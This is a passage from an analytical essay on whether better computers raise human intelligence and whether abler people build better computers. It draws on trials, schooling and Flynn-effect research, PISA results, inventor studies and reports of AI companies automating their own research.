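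The trial would need to be large, but not impossibly so. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* SDs between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

pupils per group = 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would take about 1,570 pupils in each group. But pupils in the same school resemble one another, so each extra pupil from a school adds less information. With 50 pupils per school and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between schools, the number rises 5.9-fold, to about 9,300. If tests at the start predicted half of the variation in later scores, researchers would need half as many pupils, or about 93 schools per group. Three groups would then require about 280 schools and 14,000 pupils. Governments and researchers have already run trials close to this size: the laptop trial in Peru covered 318 schools, and Ma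 and colleagues' trial had 8,647 pupils.

If such a trial found no difference, its 95 per cent range would extend about 0.07 SD either side of zero, which would make a large *a* very unlikely. A positive result would be less conclusive. Suppose the AI tutor beat the older software by 0.1 SD and the whole gain lasted into adulthood. If one step means the whole advance from the older tutors to the new ones, *a* is 0.1, and *b* would have to be 10 for the loop to sustain itself.

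Keeping the groups separate would be harder than finding the pupils, because children in the comparison schools would have chatbots at home. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, about a third of the paid adults in the no-AI group used AI despite instructions not to. Researchers could record how much AI each child used, but the trial would then measure what a well-designed tutor adds to whatever children do by themselves, rather than the effect of AI as such. The tutor's added effect may be more useful for schools to know.

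The technology would also change before the results arrived. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model behind the tutor during a trial that lasted only nine weeks. Following children from age nine into adulthood would take more than a decade, and by then the tutor they had used would be obsolete. The researchers could let the software improve during the trial, as the Sierra Leone team did, but then they would be testing a policy of always using the latest tutor and could not tell how much any particular improvement had contributed.

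A quicker option is to add a reasoning test to trials that are happening anyway. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the company's second trial with Google DeepMind has 1,525 pupils in ten British schools, runs for 12 weeks and measures learning with a separate mathematics assessment, STAR Maths. Adding half an hour of matrix puzzles at the start and end would cost very little. With four groups of about 380 pupils, the comparison could reliably detect only gains of at least 0.2 SD (3 IQ points), which would be surprisingly large for 12 weeks of mathematics.

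## What test scores across whole populations show

Most trials of teaching software have been too short to change anybody's general reasoning. Governments have unintentionally run much longer experiments by requiring children to stay in school for an extra year or two, and several armies have tested the reasoning of nearly every young man in the country for decades. These records show how far a child's surroundings can move IQ scores, up or down, though they can't isolate the effect of a computer program.

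### What an extra year of school does

People with more schooling have higher IQs on average, but clever children also tend to stay at school longer, so we can't tell from the difference how much the schooling contributed. A change in the school leaving age avoids this problem because it keeps some children at school who would otherwise have left, and whether it applies to a child depends on when and where they were born.

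Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Its 500 or so municipalities made the change in different years, so one boy might have to stay at school until about 16 while a boy of the same age in the next municipality could leave at 14. The military then tested both at about 19. Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, used the results of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958. They subtracted the change in average IQ in municipalities without the reform from the change over the same period in municipalities that had just introduced it. This removes the effects of nationwide changes and of permanent differences between municipalities.

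The reform raised average IQ by 0.6 points. It added only 0.16 years to the average boy's schooling, because most boys would have stayed on anyway. Dividing the IQ gain by the added schooling gives 3.7 IQ points for each extra year, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.9 to 5.5. The method would fail if the municipalities that reformed early were already improving faster than the rest. Brinch and Galloway checked this by pretending that each reform had happened two years before or after its real date, and they found no significant effect. However, the reform also brought in a standard academic curriculum, so part of the gain may have come from better lessons rather than extra schooling.

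*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined this study with 27 others, covering about 616,000 people in all. The studies used three methods, which gave rather different results.

| What the researchers compared | Average age at the test | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with equal childhood test scores but different amounts of schooling | 63 | 1.2 |
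| People affected and unaffected by a change in compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 |

The cut-off method gives the largest figure partly because many of its tests covered school subjects. An extra year of school added 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study using this method that had followed the children into adulthood. The comparison of adults with equal childhood scores may overstate the benefit for a different reason. Two 11-year-olds with the same score on one test may still differ in ability, and the more able child is more likely both to go to university and to do well on a later test. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once researchers allow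 for this. The changes in the law are therefore probably the best guide, at about 2 points a year, or 1.4 after a correction for possible publication bias.

Those points seem to last. In the studies of school reforms, an extra year of school added about 1.7 points at age 18 and 2.4 at age 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By contrast, gains from programs for very young children usually fade within a few years. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that extra schooling may lead people into more complex jobs, which keep their minds in practice.

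### General ability or particular skills

This is the most encouraging evidence for link 2, but it fully supports that link only if schooling raises g. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not test that because nearly all the studies reported results from separate tests and did not estimate g.

*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) had better data for the purpose. Most of the 1,091 participants, who lived in and around Edinburgh, had taken an intelligence test at school in 1947, at age 11. At about 70 they took the same test again, along with nine others. The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, schooling raises g, and with it every score. In the second, schooling raises g and also gives some tests an extra lift. In the third, schooling has separate effects on particular tests but no effect on g.

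The model in which schooling had no effect on g fitted best. Schooling was associated with higher scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on remembering a story, but had no detectable link of its own with the other three, which tested working memory. A rise in g should have raised those scores too. But the seven included a matrix test, so the benefit was not limited to knowledge from lessons.

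All three models fitted the data well, though, and the best one fitted only modestly better than the others. The participants had also left school more than half a century earlier, so schooling may have raised g for a time before the effect faded. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, used the cut-off method on 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory as well as fluid and crystallised ability. A rise in g would produce gains that broad, but separate improvements in several skills would look much the same. It is therefore still unclear whether schooling raises g in children, and the one long follow-up suggests that it improves particular skills instead.

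A further difficulty is that teaching software is meant to help pupils learn more in the same hours, not to keep them in school longer. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Amy Finn and others in which pupils at better schools did better in mathematics and English, but no better on tests of processing speed, working memory and reasoning. They also cite a 2012 German study that found larger IQ gains in academic schools than in vocational ones, so the kind of schooling may matter after all. Suppose the optimists are right and software gives every child the equivalent of one more year at school, or 2 IQ points. If that counts as one step of machine progress, *a* would be about 0.14, and *b* would have to be about 7 to sustain the loop.

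### The Flynn effect

IQ scores rose in dozens of countries during the twentieth century. James Flynn documented the rise systematically in the 1980s, and it is now called the Flynn effect. It shows up when the same people take an old and a new edition of a test. They usually score higher on the old one, because it compares them with an earlier generation. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three points a decade. At that rate, scores would rise 6 points, or 0.4 SD, in the 20 years that the educational loop needs for one turn.

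Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* explains that children's scores in arithmetic and vocabulary barely changed, and that most of the gain came from two kinds of question about abstract relations. One kind uses patterns, like Raven's matrices, and the other asks what two things have in common. A child who says that an apple and an orange are both edible gets a lower mark than one who says they are both fruit.

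If IQ scores meant the same thing in every generation, the average Briton of 1900 would have had an IQ of about 70 by the standards of 1990. The psychologist David Hambrick considers this absurd, since such a person could not have followed the rules of cricket. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, argued that the rise in scores was not a rise in g, because the tests that depend most on g were not the ones that improved most. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) recount his argument in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, and a 2013 meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier supports it. Vocabulary scores, for example, depend heavily on g, so a large rise in g should have raised them along with scores on matrix tests.

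Flynn did not think people had gained raw brainpower either. He thought they had learned to think in abstract categories and to take hypothetical questions seriously. He liked to cite the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who questioned Russian peasants in the 1920s. Luria told them that bears are always white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow at the North Pole. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the peasants said they had only ever seen brown ones.

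Jensen's and Flynn's positions are compatible, and together they weaken the case for link 2 while leaving some hope for link 3. Being able to reason about imaginary cases makes a person much better prepared to design a computer, whether or not g has risen. The rise in scores also reached the pupils most likely to become engineers. Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz looked at 1.7 million test results from American children over 20 years and found that the scores of the top 5 per cent rose about as fast as everyone else's. But learning to take hypothetical questions seriously is largely a one-off gain, which a society can't repeat once all its children have learned the habit.

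### Roads, cars and multipliers

Flynn explained the rise in scores as a feedback loop. The industrial revolution brought mass education, smaller families and new professions such as engineering, all of which rewarded abstract thinking. Better-educated people then produced more innovation, which changed work and daily life again. He compared minds and culture to cars and roads, saying that cars were slow in 1900 because the roads were terrible, and that once the roads improved, engineers had a reason to build faster cars.

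He and the economist William Dickens also worked out how small changes in surroundings could have such large effects. *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (2001) sets out to reconcile large IQ gains with twin studies, which attribute up to three quarters of the variation in adult IQ to genes. If surroundings account for the remaining quarter, a difference of one SD in surroundings corresponds to half an SD of IQ, or 7.5 points. Young Dutch men gained about 20 points on a matrix test between 1952 and 1982. To produce that gain, their average surroundings would have had to improve by 2.7 SD, to a level that fewer than one in 200 of the earlier generation had experienced.

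Dickens and Flynn answered that ability and surroundings strengthen each other. Their example was basketball. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his friends enjoys the game more, plays more, gets into a team and receives coaching, so a small advantage grows into a large one. In twin studies, the whole result appears genetic, although much of it came from practice. A second multiplier affects everybody at once. When television made basketball popular, more people played, the standard rose, and each player had to improve to keep up.

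A simplified version of the model fits in one line. Let each point of a person's own ability attract surroundings that add *p* points, and let each point of average ability among other people add *q* points. An outside push of *e* points then ends up as

one person alone: *e* / (1 − *p*)

everybody at once: *e* / (1 − *p* − *q*)

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.3 (illustrative values), a push of one point becomes 2 points for a single person and 5 points for a whole population. This is the same sum as for the human-machine loop, with *p* + *q* as the gain. Since the gain is below 1, scores stop rising when the push stops growing. If the push goes away, the extra points disappear too, which may be why children lose their advantage after an early-education program ends.

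The model shows that strong genetic influence and large environmental gains can coexist. It doesn't identify what started the rise, and the multipliers can't be calculated from the size of the rise alone. *It Runs in the Family*, a more recent study of the Flynn effect, says that the explanatory models of those years did not fully succeed. Schooling was certainly one cause in Norway, where Brinch and Galloway attribute over a third of the rise in the cohorts they studied to the reform. The psychologist Joseph Rodgers thinks there must be four or five main causes, and that better childhood nutrition and smaller families are among the most likely.

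Flynn's loop is the nearest historical precedent for the human-machine loop, and it seems to have worked over several generations. But in Flynn's account, the machines change people's jobs and leisure rather than teach them. The link from higher scores to better technology is also an assumption. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had explicitly tested whether the IQ points people gain from education improve even their own later lives.

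Scores began rising well before electronic computers existed, and the pace did not quicken as computers spread. Even if computers caused the entire rise of three points a decade, and computing power doubled every two years, each doubling would have raised average ability by 0.04 SD, so *b* would have to be 25 for the loop to sustain itself. The 0.04 figure is not a strict upper limit on *a*, because something else could have been holding scores down, and some countries gained faster. The Dutch rise of 20 points in 30 years would give about 0.09 SD per doubling, and *b* would still have to be about 11.

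### The fall

Average scores among Norwegian conscripts began to decline with men born after 1975. Some researchers suspected that less intelligent parents were having more children, and others suspected immigration. Either would change the mix of families but would not create a trend between brothers. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) examined three decades of birth cohorts and found the full rise, turning point and decline in differences between brothers. Something in young Norwegians' environment must therefore have changed in a way that lowered their scores. Bratsberg and Rogeberg's summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), makes clear that the method can rule out causes but does not identify the actual ones.

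Scores have also fallen outside Norway. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries. Dworak and colleagues review studies in which Finnish scores fell by 2 points between 1997 and 2009, and French scores fell by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2009.

The American evidence is mixed. Dworak and colleagues analysed 394,378 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for matrix puzzles and for number and letter series, but rose for mentally rotating objects. The change in verbal reasoning was below the team's threshold of 0.02 SD a year, the pace of the original Flynn effect. People chose to take this test, and the mix of test-takers may have changed over the 13 years. Trudel, Winter and Kaufman report that scores on the latest edition of the Wechsler adult test were still rising, but by 1.2 points a decade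 instead of roughly 3. The decline is as uneven as the rise was, so a loss of g is unlikely to explain it.

School results have fallen too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs an international test of 15-year-olds called PISA. The 2025 results, published on 8 September 2026, cover 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies. Average reading and mathematics scores across the member countries were the lowest PISA has recorded, according to the OECD (2026). Between 2015 and 2025, the average reading score fell by 28 points, or about a year and a half of learning, and the average mathematics score fell by 22 points, or just over a year. The average science score did not change between 2022 and 2025.

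On PISA's scale an SD is roughly 100 points, so the fall in reading is nearly 0.3 SD. That shouldn't be converted into 4 IQ points, because PISA measures attainment, meaning what pupils have learned to do in three school subjects. Pupils with a high g tend to do well in all three, but so do pupils who have had good teachers or who read a lot. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that reading fell by 14 points and mathematics by 9 over three years, while science did not change. A fall in g should have lowered all three. However, Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, notes that the countries with the largest declines in reading also tended to have the largest drops in mathematics and science. A shared cause is therefore likely, but it could be weaker reading, which hampers every subject, or less effort on a test that has no consequences for pupils, rather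 than a fall in g.

Between 2015 and 2025, computers became far more powerful and more common in classrooms, yet pupils in rich countries learned less. Whatever the exact cause, more powerful computers do not automatically make people smarter (link 1), though good software may still teach well, as the trials suggest.

### Are the machines to blame?

*The Memory Paradox* (Oakley and colleagues, 2025) links the reversal of the Flynn effect partly to cognitive offloading onto machines and partly to teaching methods that play down memorisation. Oakley and colleagues argue that people reason with what they have in memory. After recalling and using a fact many times, a person can do so without effort, which frees attention for harder problems. People who look the fact up each time never reach that stage, and they are also less likely to notice when the machine is wrong. If Oakley and colleagues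 are right, better machines could make people less capable rather than smarter.

The Norwegian tests offer some support. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that the sharp decline was in arithmetic and vocabulary. Storsve and colleagues attributed it partly to reliance on digital tools for calculation, but they also pointed to dated words in the vocabulary test. A more recent analysis suggests that the trends reflect changes in how the test works and in which skills people specialise in. The dates also don't fit the digital-tools explanation well, because men born just after 1975 took the test in the mid-1990s, before Google or smartphones existed. Pocket calculators could have harmed their arithmetic, but it is hard to see how they could have harmed their vocabulary.

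The timing fits PISA better, because reading scores peaked around 2012, about when teenagers in rich countries were getting smartphones. Education International says the PISA report links weaker literacy to longer screen time and less reading for pleasure. More than a quarter of pupils told the OECD that devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons. Generative AI arrived too late to have started the decline, since mathematics scores fell by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Pupils who said they did not use AI to draft their writing assignments outperformed those who did, but weak writers have more reason to ask for help, so the randomised trials are better evidence of the effect of using AI.

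In *The impact of digital media on children's intelligence* (2022), Bruno Sauce and colleagues followed more than 5,000 American children for two years from the age of 9 or 10. Those who played more video games than average gained about 2.5 IQ points more than the rest, after the researchers allowed for family background and genetic differences. Time on social media made no clear difference. The researchers didn't assign children to play, so other differences between them could explain the gain. Some of the tests also exercised attention and visual skills that games demand. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that screens lower intelligence in general. It resembles the result of the Romanian voucher study, in which children with new computers did better on Raven's matrices and worse at school.

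Other causes must be at work too. The pandemic closed schools in the middle of the steepest fall in mathematics, though reading was already declining. Poverty is not a promising explanation, because reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged pupils between 2022 and 2025 and by only 4 among disadvantaged ones. Phones alone can't explain the differences between countries. British teenagers have phones too, yet they read as well in 2025 as in 2022 (Sawchuk 2026, *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*). Offloading and distraction probably explain some of the recent fall in reading, but there is very little evidence that they have lowered g.

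### Three forecasts from 2016

In June 2016 Cambridge University Press asked three researchers how much smarter people would be in a hundred years. Their answers, in Haier, Flynn and Sternberg (2016), *How much smarter will we be in 100 years?*, have little in common. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist at Cornell, doubted that people had become smarter at all. IQs had risen, but war, hunger and climate change remained, and he thought societies had chosen leaders for their test scores while neglecting wisdom.

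Richard Haier, who studies the brain, was the optimist and expected neuroscience to find ways to raise intelligence dramatically. He thought that in a century methods for creating "all kinds of geniuses might be commonplace", which would achieve what link 2 requires without any teaching. He also thought profound implications might be visible within a decade. Ten years later, no treatment that raises general intelligence is in wide use.

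Flynn had told Scientific American a few years earlier that American gains were still "humming right along", but he now stressed that four things that had raised IQs were running into limits: years of schooling, the number of adults per child at home, demanding jobs and demanding leisure. Single parents had become more common, and new jobs were increasingly in services. He thought people should make better use of the minds they already had, and complained that 49 per cent of American high-school seniors in 2001 read little or nothing for pleasure. Teaching software might help with schooling and leisure, if children chose to use it. It can't put more adults in the home, and machines that take over demanding jobs would remove one of the causes Flynn named.

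## Whether abler people build better computers

A more able generation keeps the human-machine loop going only if its extra ability leads it to build better machines (link 3). Records of inventors are good evidence that abler individuals invent more. They are a much poorer guide to *b*, the machine progress gained from one SD of average ability, because *b* depends on a whole generation, on how hard the remaining problems are, and on how much of the designing people still do.

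### Who becomes an inventor

Finnish men take reasoning tests when they start military service. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, compared these scores with patent records and found that IQ was by far the best predictor of who became an inventor. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounted for 66 per cent of the variation that the model captured, and parents' education for 16 per cent. For doctors and lawyers, parents' education accounted for the most, at 40 and 53 per cent respectively.

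The 66 per cent is IQ's share of the variation the model explains, not of all the differences between inventors and other people. It also depends on what else is in the model. An earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), included each person's own education, which accounted for 82 per cent of the explained variation and left 17 per cent for IQ. Able people stay in education longer, so the two overlap. The larger figure for IQ is fairer if ability matters because it gets people through an engineering degree, while the smaller one is fairer if the degree supplies most of what an inventor needs.

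Family background also affects who becomes an inventor, even in Finland, where education is free and inequality is low. VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors* reports that Finns whose fathers had the highest incomes were about ten times as likely to invent as those whose fathers had the lowest. Much of this gap seems to come from parents' schooling rather than their money. *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention*, a follow-up by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues on 1.45 million Finns, used distance to the nearest university as a natural experiment, since living near one makes a master's degree more likely for reasons that should have little to do with talent. A parent's degree had a large causal effect on the child's chance of inventing, but the effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s. Good schools apparently did some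 of what educated parents had been doing, which gives some reason to hope that software could too.

The American gap is about as wide. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked the patents of 1.2 million inventors to tax records and found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to invent as children from the poorer half. Test scores explained little of this. PBS reports that among pupils who did well in mathematics in third grade (about age eight), those from poor families were much less likely to become inventors than those from rich ones. Scores explain more of the gap as children get older, but Bell and colleagues estimated that differences in ability at birth account for only 5.7 per cent of it.

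These findings are compatible with the Finnish ones. Ability can be the best predictor of who invents within each income group and still explain little of the gap between the groups, if the groups differ more in other ways. Bell and colleagues think the main difference is exposure to invention in childhood. Growing up among inventors in a field makes a child more likely to invent in it, and the effects are also specific to gender. Better schools in general would not produce this pattern, so the researchers think role models and networks are more likely causes. They call the talented children who never had this exposure "lost Einsteins".

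Exposure might let the human-machine loop skip link 2. A program that shows a gifted child what engineers do might lead her to become one without raising her general ability. Peake's teaching game could have worked this way. But the role models in Bell and colleagues' data were people the children grew up near, and a character on a screen may not have the same effect. The benefit would also run out once every gifted child had been exposed.

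The best evidence on very high ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 gifted adolescents into adulthood. *Ability Differences among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) covers 1,586 people in the top 1 per cent who had taken the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, by the age of 13. More than 25 years later, those with higher early scores were more likely to hold a patent or to have published a scientific paper, even among people with the same level of degree. Extra ability continued to help throughout the top 1 per cent.

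Ability did not fully explain who held patents in this group either. Vanderbilt University (2006) reported that, in a group with exceptionally high SAT scores, 17.8 per cent of the men and 4.3 per cent of the women held a patent, compared with 1 per cent of American adults. Since the men and women had all scored so highly, the fourfold difference between them must come largely from something other than ability, such as their interests, the careers open to them or the people they knew. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, found that preferences measured in adolescence helped to predict the kind of work people went into.

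### From one person to a generation

These studies compared people who already differed in ability, rather than raising anyone's ability. Such comparisons can overstate how much a general rise in ability would increase invention, even if ability does cause invention.

Suppose a chip company has ten research posts and hires the best ten of a hundred applicants. An applicant who gains 15 IQ points might move from twentieth place to fifth, get a post and file patents for the rest of her career. If all hundred gain 15 points, the company still hires ten people, probably the same ten. They may do better work, but the number of inventors stays the same. A study of individuals would count all the success of the applicant who gained 15 points alone as a return on ability, although part of it came from displacing someone else. Similarly, two teams often race to patent the same invention, and if both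 become faster, they produce that one invention only a little sooner.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. Able engineers make their colleagues more productive, and Hanson's thousands of small insights come from a large community. A small rise in the average also produces a large rise in the number of exceptional people. If scores follow a bell curve, about 1.3 people in a thousand score above 145. Raising everybody by 3 points, or 0.2 SD, would nearly double that to 2.6. If a few brilliant people account for most of the progress in computing, *b* could be larger than the average engineer's improvement would suggest.

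This argument assumes that the extra high scorers are like the old ones, and the Flynn effect suggests they may not be. By the same arithmetic, the 20 points that young Dutch men gained in 30 years multiplied the share scoring above the old 145 mark by about 35. Dutch invention did not rise nearly that much. Either the gains were mostly in specific skills, as Jensen and Flynn both thought in different ways, or exceptional ability is not the main thing that limits invention.

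### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chip density has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pace known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered a draft of the paper, puts the fall in research productivity, or progress per researcher, at about 6.8 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every industry they examined, and Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews complementary evidence from other researchers.

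These figures allow a rough calculation of *b*. A decline of 6.8 per cent a year takes about 41 years to reach a factor of 18, which is time for about 20 doublings of chip density. The workforce doubled just over four times in the same period (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). Each doubling of the workforce therefore went with about five doublings of density. If one SD of average ability multiplies what the research workforce can do by a factor *m*, then

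*b* = 5 × log₂(*m*)

For example, if an extra SD makes each researcher as productive as two, *b* is 5. In the Jones model, the 5 in this formula is λ/β, so it gets smaller as ideas get harder to find.

If productivity did not fall, *b* would have no limit, because doubling the effective workforce would permanently double the rate of progress, adding ten extra doublings every 20 years. Since productivity does fall, a stronger workforce reaches the hard problems sooner, and its lead levels off at about five extra doublings.

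The table shows how large *m* would have to be for the loop to sustain itself at different values of *a*. The second and third rows are based on the Flynn effect, with the generous assumption that computers caused all of it.

| Rise in ability per doubling (*a*) | *b* needed for a gain of 1 | Factor by which one SD must multiply research output (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 5 | 2 |
| 0.09 SD (Dutch conscripts) | 11 | 4.6 |
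| 0.04 SD (three points a decade) | 25 | 32 |
| 0.02 SD | 50 | about 1,000 |

Nobody has measured *m*. A factor of 2 is not absurd, given how much patent rates vary with test scores. A factor of 32 would mean that a thousand engineers with an average IQ of 115 could do the work of 32,000 with an average of 100, which is very hard to believe.

Children who learn from better software today would take about 20 years to become engineers. If research productivity keeps falling by 6.8 per cent a year, it will be about a quarter of its current level by then. They would have to be about four times as productive as current engineers just to keep Moore's law on schedule with the same number of people.

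Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the draft put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. It would be odd to expect the step from 32 million to 64 million to take no more people than the step from one to two. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity had risen more than a millionfold. This is a good argument against treating exponential growth as natural, but it does not change the calculation of *b*, which needs only the number of doublings a given workforce produced. Whether a doubling is the right unit depends on what the machines are for. If a teaching program improves by about the same amount each time computing power doubles, then doublings are the right unit for the loop.

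The decline may be partly due to a drop in researchers' average ability. An industry that hires 18 times as many researchers probably can't keep the same standard, and less able recruits would have lowered output per head even if the problems had got no harder. That would support link 3. But these researchers had far better computers than their predecessors, and most of them grew up while test scores were rising. Productivity fell anyway, so whatever the loop contributed in those decades was too weak to make up for the increasing difficulty.

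### Better engineers through genetics

The physicist Stephen Hsu is much more optimistic about what abler people could do. In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he argues that smarter people and smarter machines will advance together. He attributes the computer revolution to "a handful of geniuses", especially Alan Turing and John von Neumann, and thinks AI research already pushes very bright people to their limits. Engineers can tune deep neural networks but don't really understand them. Hsu finds it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper understanding, so he proposes making people who are better able to understand them.

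Hsu's method for raising intelligence is to edit or select embryos. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on cognitive ability, and machine learning can find them by comparing the genomes of about a million people. Smarter people would then invent better machine learning, which would find more ways to improve human DNA. Hsu estimates that improving all the variants at once could raise ability by roughly 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000.

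A simple model shows how a number like that could arise. In it, 10,000 variants each raise or lower ability by one unit with equal probability. Most of these effects cancel out, so the SD is only √10,000, or 100 units. Somebody with every variant in the favourable form would be 10,000 units above average, which is 100 SDs. The model assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond any combination that has ever existed in a person. They may well not, because they were estimated in ordinary people, and because skull size and energy supply limit the brain.

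Even a hundredth of Hsu's figure would be one SD, more than any educational program in the evidence so far has reliably added to general ability. His loop would therefore have a far larger *a* than Peake's, and the gain would not fade when lessons stopped. But the gain would come from genetics, so it doesn't support the claim that computers can teach people to be more intelligent. The generational lag would also remain, because an edited embryo would take as long to grow up as any other child.

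Hsu expected the process to have begun by 2050 and doubted that machines would advance as fast as experts then predicted. Machines have since advanced much faster than he expected, without a generation of enhanced engineers and without anyone fully understanding the networks. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gives a different account of this progress, in which ideas that change a whole field arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, von Neumann's kind of ability has been less of a constraint than Hsu thought, and much of the remaining work is suitable for machines.

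### Machines that do the designing

AI companies now hand a large part of that work to their own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, where "leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

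An obvious weakness of the index is that Claude did the grading. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and agents carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude assign the level of automation. The exact percentage may be off, but a rise from 1% to 26% is too big for lenient grading to explain.

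According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the filing does not define "contribution". The increase in code does not mean that engineers became 45 times as productive. In the second quarter, when the increase was eightfold, Anthropic said that this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

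METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

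In a second METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks that matter for AI research. They measured the length of task a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. METR's earlier tests had shown that length doubling about every four months, and it was still growing exponentially. The models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

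### What is left for human ability

If overall progress doubled, research labour must have grown by much more, because progress also needs computing power for training and experiments. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better methods are only one source of better models, so for overall progress to double, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding those methods, and the supply of computing power does not change, research output rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speed-up then takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra settles on about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Redwood Research had guessed about five in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, so the figure is uncertain.

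Suppose the figure is ten and one standard deviation of extra ability makes people 50 per cent more productive (an illustrative value). How much this adds to progress depends on how human and machine labour combine.

The contributions of people and AI agents might simply add up. AI agents would then be like nine extra colleagues for every human researcher, and making the people 50 per cent more productive would raise the total from 10 to 10.5, or by 5 per cent. By the formula from Moore's law, *b* would drop from about 2.9, its value when people do everything, to about 0.35. To sustain the loop, each doubling of computing power would have to raise average ability by nearly 3 SDs. Each turn of the loop also improves the machines, which makes human ability matter less. With 99 machine colleagues per researcher, *b* would be below 0.04.

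Machines might instead multiply what each person does. Cotra describes the uplift as though every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside, and a better researcher would make better use of all ten. The total then goes from 10 to 15, and *b* stays at about 2.9. Taking the 5 from chip design is a big simplification in both cases, since AI research may run out of easy ideas faster or slower than the chip industry has. But the contrast between adding and multiplying doesn't depend on it.

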